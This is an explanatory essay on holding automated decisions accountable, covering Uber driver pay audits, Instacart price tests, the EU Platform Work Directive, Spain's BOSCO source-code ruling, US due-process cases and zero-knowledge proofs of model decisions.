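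The case is at its earliest stage. Under the Dutch law on collective claims, known as WAMCA, other organisations can first file competing claims. The court must then decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers before it considers Uber's pay system. Drivers pay nothing to join, but the foundation's site, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, explains that a litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, is covering the costs in return for a share of any compensation. That share is at most 25%, or 22.5% for union members, and the foundation will try to have Uber pay it instead.

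### The Platform Work Directive

Drivers who wanted to know the logic behind a decision had to show that software alone had made it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, removes that condition for people who work through platforms. Its rules on software apply to decisions that automated systems "take or support", including decisions about pay for individual jobs, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee approve the result. Most of these rules also protect the self-employed.

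Platforms must tell workers which data their systems use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the decisions. They must do this by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Workers can also take their data, including ratings and reviews, with them or have the platform send it to someone else, such as a union. The platform must provide free tools for this, which should prevent a repeat of the French drivers' trouble with their files.

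Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. This seems to rule out the instant fraud block that Uber used, even if it lasts only a few hours. Platforms can fairly object that someone using a stolen account can do a lot of damage before an employee looks at it on a Sunday night. But automatic blocks harm honest drivers when the software is wrong, and platforms could hire people for the night shift instead.

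Workers can get an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or pay compensation if it cannot. The drafting is awkward because the correction may be due before the reply. A driver who asks for a review ten days after a decision to close their account could wait until day 24 for an answer, although the correction would be due by day 14.

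These rights to reasons and review do not cover self-employed people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms. Uber drivers probably keep the rights, because that regulation concerns online intermediaries and the Court of Justice classed Uber as a transport service in 2017. Other platforms may have more room to argue that their workers are business users.

The directive also gives workers' representatives a role in checking the software. They receive detailed information about every system before the platform starts using it, can request reviews on a worker's behalf, and can go to court in support of workers. They may also hire an expert to examine planned changes, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. This puts them in a better position than a single driver with a CSV file. Representatives of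 self-employed drivers have fewer rights and no claim to a paid expert, so a driver's employment status matters. The directive presumes an employment relationship where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. In a court case, the judge can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material.

Member states had to turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four of the 27 did so in time. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) statement had urged them to act two days before the deadline. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so drivers in the other 23 countries have to rely on the GDPR until their own parliaments act. The directive doesn't cover drivers in the UK, who brought the first Amsterdam cases.

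## Pooling records to test pay and prices

A driver's own trip records can't show whether dynamic pay was fair, because the driver also needs to compare them with what other drivers would have been offered.

Suppose a platform offers one trip to six drivers in the same minute:

| Driver | Minutes from the passenger | Share of offers accepted last month | Pay offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 95% | £9.40 |
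| B | 2 | 60% | £11.00 |
| C | 2 | 52% | £11.00 |
| D | 6 | 71% | £11.80 |
| E | 3 | 64% | £11.20 |
| F | 2 | 93% | £9.40 |

Driver A sees only the £9.40 offer, which looks odd beside the others. B and C were just as close to the passenger and were offered £11. D and E were offered 20p more for each extra minute of driving to the passenger, which explains why their offers were higher but not why A was offered less than B and C. A possible reason is that A and F accept nearly every offer in the table, and a platform that knew this could expect them to work for less.

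One trip can't confirm this. If the platform picked two of the six drivers at random for the low offer, it would pick the two who accept most often one time in 15. An analyst who checked five unrelated traits, such as age or type of car, would have a 29% chance of finding at least one match like this by luck. More trips solve the problem, because the chance of A and F randomly getting the low offers on three separate trips is 1 in 3,375.

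In 2024, the American media non-profit More Perfect Union sat seven experienced Uber drivers in Los Angeles at a table with their phones side by side. Novara Media's *Taken for a Ride* (2025) reports that Uber offered the same ride to more than one of them 46 times, and that the pay differed for 63% of those rides. Uber blamed differences in the phones' GPS positions. A longer test could check that explanation, because random GPS errors should give each driver the higher offer about equally often, while personalised pay would keep giving it to the same drivers.

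### The audit of 258 Uber drivers

Most drivers never meet, but researchers can compare their records. Binns and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, which made access requests on drivers' behalf. The researchers used the replies received between October 2023 and December 2024, which covered 258 drivers in the UK and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

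A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from Uber's guidance, weekly earnings reports and the drivers, and wrote a tool to clean and join the tables. The tool ran on an office laptop at Worker Info Exchange that only one senior member of staff could use. The researchers' own copies had no names and used a code in place of each driver's ID. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. One recalled a passenger who paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

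The files included the passenger's fare, which the app hides from drivers. The files didn't link payments to particular trips, so the researchers matched the two by time. They could check the matches for older trips, because the files also listed Uber's commission, which always came to the correct 20% or 25% of the matching fare. From February 2022 until February 2023, when dynamic pricing began in London, the fare column didn't show what passengers had paid, so the audit has no figures for Uber's share in the year just before that change.

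| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before with the year after, adjusted for inflation, and don't subtract costs such as fuel. They differ so much because Uber pays drivers only from the moment they accept a job, while a British employment tribunal counted waiting time as work too.

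Dividing one pay figure by the other gives the approximate share of working time that Uber paid for, which fell from 60% to 53%. That fall accounts for about four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay, and lower pay for the trips themselves accounts for the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

Uber's share became much less regular. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber says its average share has been stable for years, and the audit supports this, because the mean share per trip is still 25%. But Uber tends to take a larger percentage of expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

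The rise from £8.47 to £11.70 probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes a year when the commission was still 20%. If the figures are not adjusted for inflation, that also explains some of the increase.

To measure predictability, Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips to predict pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day, and then tested them on other years. They scored the models with

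R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. The researchers concluded that what drivers had learned about which trips paid well may no longer help them, though drivers could learn the new patterns in time.

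This is the least convincing finding. A score of −54 means squared errors 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A change in pay could cause that, but so could a column that changed its meaning, as the fare column did. The model trained on 2019 data also scored 0.83 on 2024 data, so the old patterns had not become useless.

To test whether pay became more unequal, the researchers selected the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers earning less than before and 21 earning more. These two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and diverged afterwards, but sorting drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell would make the groups diverge even in an ordinary year. Comparing the spread of pay in the two years would be a better test. The split of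 93 to 21 is good evidence that most of these drivers lost out, but not that pay became more unequal.

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in three months. That total is weak evidence about hourly pay, because it also grows when Uber adds drivers. The researchers have published their code and data, so Uber could point out any errors.

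### What the audit can establish about cause

Dynamic pricing caused the variation in Uber's share, which had been fixed before. The fall in pay is harder to attribute. Most of it came from longer waits, which drivers at the researchers' workshop blamed on a wave of new recruits. Extra drivers would have lengthened waits under the old tariff too. Dynamic pricing may also have contributed, if higher fares put passengers off. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate its effect from changes in demand, traffic and the workforce.

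The drivers were also volunteers who signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay system and has since backed a lawsuit over it. Drivers whose pay had just dropped had more reason to sign up than those whose pay had risen, which would exaggerate the fall. But drivers who quit because of the new system would be missing from the group of 114, which would make the fall look smaller. The sample was younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole, with 58% under 40 compared with 32%. A larger sample of volunteers would reduce random error but not these biases.

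A comparison between cities would better show whether dynamic pricing lowered pay. Uber introduced it in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the UK by that summer. Suppose that between winter and spring hourly pay fell by £2 in London and by £1.20 in a city still on the old tariff. If the two markets would otherwise have moved in the same way, dynamic pricing caused the extra 80p fall in London. But Uber never announced the exact dates for each region, most of the drivers in the audit worked in London, and the comparison could cover only a few months.

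### The Instacart test

Shoppers are easier to compare than drivers, because they can all check the price of the same box of cereal at the same moment. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the think tank Groundwork Collaborative joined Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to test Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. In September 2025 they ran five tests, each for a different Safeway or Target store. Most volunteers joined a video call, entered the same store address, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers could use data from 193 of the 437 people who reported prices, because the others had sent incomplete files or made mistakes such as choosing the wrong size of box.

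Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington store had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The total for an identical basket varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34 and others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

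Pooling the prices showed that they differed, but it did not show which price was standard. At the Seattle store, 8% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99, while 62% saw it at $4.89, the highest price. The report presents the higher price as an overcharge. Instacart says most customers see the standard price. If that was $4.89, the other shoppers were getting a discount.

The report estimates that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The family would pay that much extra only if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. Each volunteer signed up for a single test, so the results can't show whether the same people keep getting high prices.

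Instacart said that only 10 retailers ran these tests, which assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then admitted copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This fits random assignment, though 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out a small effect. According to Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025), Instacart also complained that the report had failed to distinguish between A/B tests (randomised experiments), dynamic pricing and surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set individual prices). Instacart has a point, because only surveillance pricing would mean that a shopper's own data had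 raised the price.

The test still had quick results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded details of Instacart's pricing software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). According to Common Dreams, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on 22 December and promised that families shopping for the same items at the same time and store would see the same prices. Tests of discounts and promotions continue, and New York's attorney general announced an inquiry in January 2026, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Discounts need watching too, because in the September tests all shoppers at one store saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

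### When no two trips are the same

Prices that change by the second are harder to compare. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices for identical routes in March and April 2026, generally within six minutes of each other. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices on a route was 42.4%. Uber objected that a trip depends on when someone requests it and on market conditions at that moment, so no two of these trips were the same and there is no baseline. Lyft said that dozens of people checking the same route could have pushed up the price.

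Consumer Reports had no data on the supply of drivers or on traffic, so it can't rule out that they caused some of the price gaps. But on many routes, large groups of volunteers saw prices within a few cents of each other, which suggests that the software started from a common price. Discounts then spread the prices out. In Phoenix, 18 people who checked at 5:47 pm saw base prices between about $55 and $60 but final prices between $41.21 and $56.96. Both companies admit they use personal data for promotions, though they deny using it for base prices.

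Uber then used the anonymised data to re-identify the volunteers and found errors in three people's entries. One of them had checked prices for rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. Consumer Reports removed that volunteer's prices, and the median gap fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. Uber's check improved the result, but it also showed that a company can identify people in pooled data by matching it to its own logs. This is a greater risk for drivers who fear retaliation than for passengers.

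### New York's label

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required businesses to display the warning "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to any price set that way. Personal data includes anything that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law exempts ride-hailing companies that use location data only to calculate fares from mileage and duration, as well as certain insurers and financial institutions, LexBlog notes.

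Suppose the label appears beside headphones priced at $92. The shop might charge an unknown customer $100 or $80, and the label would be the same. Groundwork Collaborative criticises the law because shoppers don't learn which data the shop used or whether that data raised the price. This is like telling the loan applicant that the lender had used their records, without mentioning the missed payment.

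The label does let shoppers know when a comparison is worthwhile. Talk of the Sound's *AG James Sounds Alarm on Secret Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports the attorney general's advice to compare offers with other people's, and to compare a price before and after doing something the business can track, such as searching for the item elsewhere. But if a friend sees the headphones at $85 with the same label, both prices are personal and neither is a baseline. If businesses had to show the price for an unknown customer next to the personal one, shoppers would have that baseline without a pooled test.

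If businesses obey the law, two shoppers who see different unlabelled prices should be able to put the difference down to changing demand or a random experiment. Instacart's tests would not have needed the label if its account of them is right. If a pooled test showed that unlabelled prices followed customers' browsing or location, that would be evidence of a violation. Shoppers can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone lost money, according to the law firm BCLP.

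Some states have gone beyond requiring disclosure. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Maryland banned certain forms of personalised pricing in 2026, and that New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July. New York's legislature has sent its governor a similar ban. With a ban, shoppers don't have to work out how much their data cost them, but someone still has to detect the practice, and a price gap alone doesn't show that personal data caused it.

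### The reason for one offer

Suppose a union pools records of a million trips and finds that drivers who accept nearly every offer earn 8% less for comparable trips. Driver A could use this to support a complaint to a regulator or join a collective claim. The finding would not show why A's offer that evening was £9.40. The platform might have lowered it because A rarely refuses, A's phone might have reported the wrong position, or A might have been in a random price test.

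Uber's drivers have grounds to suspect personalisation. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that it was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. But when Binns and colleagues compared drivers who lost pay with those who didn't, they found no clear difference in hours or experience. Drivers who earned as much as before or more tended to accept slightly more offers, the opposite of the pattern in the invented table. Even a strong pattern would describe the average driver and could be wrong about A. To find the reason for the £9.40, A would need the platform's own record of that offer.

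## Source code and due process in public decisions

A ride-hailing company can argue that how it sets pay is its own business. A welfare ministry has less room for this argument, because its job is to apply a law that anyone can read. If the law grants a subsidy to households below a certain income, the law itself determines who qualifies, and anyone who knows a household's circumstances should be able to work out the answer.

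One argument for opening government software is that programmers who automate a benefit have to turn the statute into exact instructions. If no official reviews the results, those instructions are in effect the law that applicants face. If the ministry keeps them secret, a programming error can take a benefit away from people who are entitled to it, even though the published law has not changed. A ministry also has weaker reasons for secrecy than a lender, because it does not compete with anyone to hand out subsidies.

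A sceptic can answer that officials have always relied on internal manuals and their own judgement, and that refused applicants could appeal without knowing what the official was thinking. Spanish courts heard both arguments in a dispute that lasted seven years.

### BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. People apply to an electricity supplier, which uses government software called BOSCO to check whether they qualify. BOSCO checks public databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system, and returns a result without reasons. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, someone earning less than 940 euros a month would save 85 euros a year, and someone earning less than 470 would save 137, so hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a refusal.

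After the government tightened the rules, existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million people were approved, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may study. Before the change, 2.4 million people were recipients, and an estimated 4.5 million qualified. The BOSCO program may not be responsible for much of that gap, because many people never applied. It could be at fault only for the rejections, which AlgorithmWatch puts at more than half a million. It is unclear how many of those were wrong.

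Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had already turned the rules into its own program. In June 2018 it launched an online calculator with Spain's market regulator, as La Marea's *Una aplicación para que ninguna persona con derecho al bono social* (2018) reported. People could enter their circumstances, find out whether they were entitled to the discount and get help applying for it. People whom BOSCO had refused then began to contact Civio. FSFE explains that BOSCO automatically rejected one of them, a retired widow, although her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the usual limit.

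On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code (the instructions as programmers write them) and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency, Spain's freedom of information authority. According to the Tribunal Supremo's eventual judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the ministry argued that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that others could copy the program. It also argued that code is not public information because the transparency law covers "contents" and "documents", not computer programs.

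In February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument, which the ministry had hardly explained, but accepted that copyright protects code as it protects a literary work. It ordered the ministry to release everything else. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what BOSCO does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists types of applicants and the program's response to each. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* recounts that Civio used the design documents to show that BOSCO contained errors. In court it cited two: BOSCO refused widows, and it asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require.

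The first court to hear the case ruled against Civio in December 2021, holding that these documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. It added that a public body, not a program, had made each decision, so a dissatisfied applicant could challenge it in the usual way.

Neither point is convincing. A specification describes what the programmers meant to build, so it won't show mistakes they made while building it. Applicants may also be unable to contest a refusal in the usual way. *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a legal commentary from El Derecho, points out that the final decision to apply the discount is a private act by the electricity company, so refused applicants have to rely on consumer protection law. They would be disputing the refusal with a company that had only passed on an unexplained answer.

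The security argument also returned, in more detail. A senior government IT official testified that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to reach tax and social security records, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or impersonate the ministry in scams. The National Cryptologic Centre added that publishing any program's code makes its flaws more dangerous. The argument has some merit, but it applies to all software, and the same government had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The National High Court nevertheless accepted the argument in April 2024 and upheld the refusal. By then the Council of Transparency had dropped its opposition to releasing the code. Civio had to pay 3,500 euros in legal costs for the two defeats.

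### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and granted Civio access to the code. It accepted that publishing code can carry risks, but objected that the lower courts had taken the government's assertions at face value and had not weighed them against the public interest in this program.

According to Civio's account of the judgment, the Court found that the government had pointed to a "mere risk of potential harm" to its copyright without saying what the harm would be. Copyright also counts for less when a public body owns the program and does not sell it. On security, the Court reasoned that designers can generally foresee the risks and build the software to withstand them, and that outside scrutiny can expose unnoticed flaws. If the risk of attack were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program.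 The Court also agreed with Civio that reading the program does not require access to applicants' personal data.

On the other side, BOSCO makes its decisions automatically and gives no reasons, and Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work. The Court also wrote of a "multiplier effect": an official who misreads a form harms one applicant, while an error in BOSCO denies the discount to thousands. This answers the sceptic's comparison with human officials well. People could accept officials' unexplained judgement partly because different officials made different mistakes, and an applicant could ask one of them for a reason.

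The Court called access to public information a constitutional right and held that authorities must explain in understandable terms how their decision-making algorithms work. Judges must still weigh each case, so the source code of a program that a company owns or that looks for fraud might stay secret. The ruling also has no force outside Spain. FSFE notes that a French law of 2016 treats source code as a government document, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. It also notes that the Dutch parliament successfully refused to release the code of its video app.

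The ruling did not restore anyone's discount, because each refused applicant has to make their own challenge. According to its 2025 management report, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of that year and planned to have the ruling enforced in 2026. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, described a grant of 25,000 euros to Civio for mapping where public bodies fail to comply with the ruling (Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*). There seems to have been no announcement of a handover since. The known errors therefore come from complaints and design documents, and it is unknown whether the code contains others.

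### Two programs and one rule

Suppose a country grants a subsidy to any household that has an income of at most 900 euros a month, has three or more children, or lives entirely on minimum state pensions. In the ministry's program, one programmer wrote "less than 900" instead of "at most 900", and another forgot that a widow's pension is a state pension. A civic group writes its own program from the published rule and runs both programs on the same invented households.

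| Household | Group's program | Ministry's program |
|---|---|---|
| One worker earning 700 euros | Yes | Yes |
| One worker earning 900 euros | Yes | No |
| Couple with three children and 3,000 euros | Yes | Yes |
| Widow on a minimum widow's pension of 950 euros | Yes | No |
| Couple with one child and 1,500 euros | No | No |

Every disagreement between the programs means that at least one is wrong or that the rule is unclear, and someone can settle it by reading the relevant sentence of the rule. The group only has to look at the cases where the answers differ, so it doesn't need to understand all of the ministry's program. Real benefits have more conditions, but a computer can run the programs on a million invented households overnight, including tricky ones exactly at the income limit.

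Sometimes the disagreement between the two programs will show that the law is ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether the widow's household lives entirely on pensions if she has a lodger with a job. The ministry's programmer must have picked an answer, perhaps without noticing. Once the programs differ, the applicant can ask a court to decide.

Without the code, the group could compare answers only for real applicants who came forward, as the refused widow did in Spain. The specification might show the missing pension, if the mistake was in it, but it probably wouldn't show the wrong sign at 900 euros. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* links to BOSCO's functional analysis and test cases, so anyone can check those against the regulations, but running BOSCO on invented applicants requires the program itself.

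This method finds errors in the rule as the program applies it, and would also expose a calculation with no basis in the statute, such as the income averaging behind Australia's Robodebt scheme. It does not find errors in the data, such as the wrongly matched car that led to Bismillah Bee losing her rice.

### Due process in the United States

American courts have addressed the same problem under the Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process. Property here includes benefits a person is legally entitled to and some public jobs. To decide what process is due, judges weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how much a further safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Keeping a formula secret counts against the government on the second, because outsiders cannot find the formula's errors.

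Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state introduced a formula that sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed that the software did not handle diabetes properly and miscoded cerebral palsy. These errors gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Both arose when a software company put the formula into code, so a description of the method would not have revealed them.

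A federal judge held that Arkansas's notices failed to explain adequately why people's hours had fallen. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments. Neither court ordered the state to publish the program. The state judge's ruling was the stronger remedy because it stopped the cuts for everyone, but it concerned how the state had adopted the formula, so a state that follows the procedure can still lawfully adopt a bad one.

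When Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, and it called the formula a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose it. The formula was in a spreadsheet, and the state had fitted it to past spending records after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge found the formula so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He required the state to fix it and to explain its budget decisions properly, and in a later settlement the state agreed to develop a new method.

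The lawyers and experts in Idaho did more than recompute the budgets. Even if the spreadsheet added up correctly for every claimant, the budgets would still have been wrong because the formula came from bad data.

The Houston school district scored its teachers with a statistical system from the software company SAS and used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. The system estimated how much each teacher's students had progressed in standardised tests compared with what it had predicted. SAS kept the method secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores. During a lawsuit over the system, the teachers' expert got more access to it than any teacher had, but still could not reproduce the scores.

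Even an obvious mistake was hard to fix. The system scored all teachers together, so correcting one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The district therefore told teachers that it could not reanalyse one score on its own.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge compared the teachers' scores to drug test results. An earlier court had ruled for air traffic controllers fired over laboratory results, because the laboratory had destroyed the samples and the controllers could not have them retested. Houston's teachers had no way to check their scores either, so the judge let their due process claim go to trial. He dismissed their claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all.

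The judge did not require SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled later that year and agreed not to end teachers' contracts over scores the teachers could not verify. Unlike the Spanish ruling, which gave Civio the right to see BOSCO's code, the settlement revealed nothing about the system to the public. But it protected the teachers at once, while Civio had to wait for the code. The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong.

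### When a model has learned its rule

Source code is much less informative when a model has learned its rule from data. BOSCO must contain the income limits somewhere, as numbers that a reader can compare with the regulation. A neural network's code contains little more than instructions for multiplying and adding, and nearly the same code could screen benefit claims or sort photographs. The two models would differ mainly in their weights, the numbers learned in training, which are usually in a separate file.

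If an agency also releases the model's weights, an expert can recompute the score of anyone whose inputs are available. This would catch a bug in the live system or a secret change of model. It would not show that the score was right, because no statute specifies what the score should be. Someone can look up the answer when two programs disagree about the widow's pension, but two learned models can disagree about whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud without either containing a mistake.

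Experts can still examine where such a model came from, as they did in Idaho, and test whether its predictions come true. That requires the training data, which consists of other people's records. The Supreme Court dismissed the privacy objection in the BOSCO case because the code contained no applicant's details. That argument does not work for training data, and it is weaker for weights because large models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A court can let an expert see such material in confidence, but then the public has to rely on the expert.

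Agencies can avoid much of this difficulty by not using learned models where the law already determines the answer. A learned model that predicts whether someone meets an income limit can at best match the correct calculation. The difficulty remains for tasks that no statute reduces to a formula, such as matching unemployed people with vacancies.

The first Spanish test concerns such a system, an AI that matches jobseekers with job offers. The regional government of Galicia and its transparency commission have refused to share its model, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026). They argue that publication would deprive them of their return on investment and cause unspecified security problems. The security argument looks weak after the BOSCO ruling. With the investment argument, they are trying to identify the concrete harm that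 the national government never described, but it seems hard to reconcile with the Court's view that public software is not a market good. Civio has appealed to the region's high court.

Other agencies do not own the models they use. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) found that eight of the 17 systems in the Basque government's official register use Microsoft or OpenAI, and that none of the 17 has a documented audit. The employment service profiles jobseekers, and the housing department groups applicants for public housing by age, sex and income. When a system runs on a company's model, the government may have no weights to release, and a court could not cite public ownership as a reason to discount the company's copyright. The government could still publish its own part of the system, including the instructions and data it sends to the model.

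Even someone who receives a complete copy of a system has to trust that it matches the one in use. Civio asked for the version of BOSCO "currently in production", and it could test a copy by checking whether it reproduces decisions that applicants have already received. That is feasible for a program whose rules seldom change. For a model that changes often, the applicant needs evidence that the copy is the version that made the decision. Cryptographic proofs aim to supply that evidence without disclosing the model.

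## Cryptographic proof of a decision

A lender can keep its model secret and still prove to a refused applicant that the model it promised to use produced the refusal from the applicant's own data. The applicant or an adviser runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof, usually in under a second. The applicant does not have to understand the model, win a court case or trust the lender's letter.

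A lender that secretly used a different model could write a convincing letter or hand over the wrong source code, but it would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed using cryptographic tools from the 1980s for decisions such as whether to grant a visa, audit a tax return or approve a loan. They doubted that publishing the rules would be enough, because a taxpayer who has read the audit rule can still wonder whether an official singled them out on a whim. They argued that organisations should instead demonstrate procedural regularity, meaning that they decide every case by the same rules and fixed those rules before they knew whom they would affect. Otherwise a corrupt tax office could guess what a particular person's return will contain and write an audit rule that picks it out.

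Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery that awards 50,000 US residence visas a year. Publishing its program would prove little, because an official could run the draw again and again until a friend won. (A US court convicted a lottery association employee of rigging a draw with software the employee had installed.) For random decisions, the researchers suggest that each applicant enter a number, which the program combines with a secret number the agency fixed long before, so that neither side can steer the result.

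### From the commitment to the check

Suppose the lender in the loan example wants to be able to prove its refusals. Before it takes any applications, it commits to its model by running a program that turns the model file into a short string of characters, the commitment. It then publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. They compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, because nobody can work out the model from the string and the lender cannot find a second model that gives the same string.

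A model this small needs an extra precaution because a rival could guess its secret, the four numbers 50, 10, 40 and 15. If the rival assumed that each was a whole number from 0 to 100, there would be about 104 million combinations, and a laptop could compute the string for all of them in minutes. The lender therefore mixes a long random number into the commitment and keeps that number to open the commitment later.

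When the application arrives, the lender also commits to the inputs it holds about the applicant (B), computes the score and commits to the result (C). It then generates a zero-knowledge proof that the model it already committed to (A) turns the inputs in B into the result in C. It sends the applicant the proof, the inputs and the score. Everyone else sees only the strings, so a journalist could confirm that a thousand refusals came from the same model without learning anything about the applicants.

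The applicant's program compares the proof with the published commitment. If the lender had used the version that gives the debt ratio a weight of 60, the score would be 34, and no valid proof would connect it to the published model. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of swap with two versions of a mortgage model, and the software rejected a proof from one version when it was checked against the other.

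The lender can publish commitments for every decision and generate proofs only when someone asks, as long as it keeps its old models and records. A judge can also order the lender to reveal what it committed to, and can be sure that it has not since replaced a discriminatory model with a neutral one. If the lender claims to have lost the contents, the judge can presume that they would have counted against it.

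### How a calculation becomes a short proof

In verifiable computation, one party does a computation and another confirms the result without redoing it. A zero-knowledge proof allows this while keeping some of the information secret. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A claimant could prove that their income is below the limit without disclosing it. In the loan example, the lender keeps its formula secret.

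The software first rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications. The applicant's score becomes five equations:

- 10 × 2 = 20 (points for income, in thousands of euros)
- 0.35 × 2,000 = 700 (the debt ratio)
- 40 × 0.35 = 14 (points lost for debts)
- 15 × 1 = 15 (points lost for the missed payment)
- 50 + 20 − 14 − 15 = 41 (the score)

The second line replaces a division. The lender has already divided 700 by 2,000, and the equation checks the answer by multiplying back. Many steps are easier to check than to do, and the designers of these systems use this wherever they can. For functions that are awkward to write as multiplications, such as exponentials, the software looks up the answer in a fixed table and proves that the input and output appear there as a pair.

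The applicant knows the income, the debts, the missed payment and the score. The lender has to prove that it knows secret weights that satisfy all five equations and match the published commitment. Without the commitment, the proof would be worthless, because the lender could satisfy the equations with a starting score of 41 and weights of zero.

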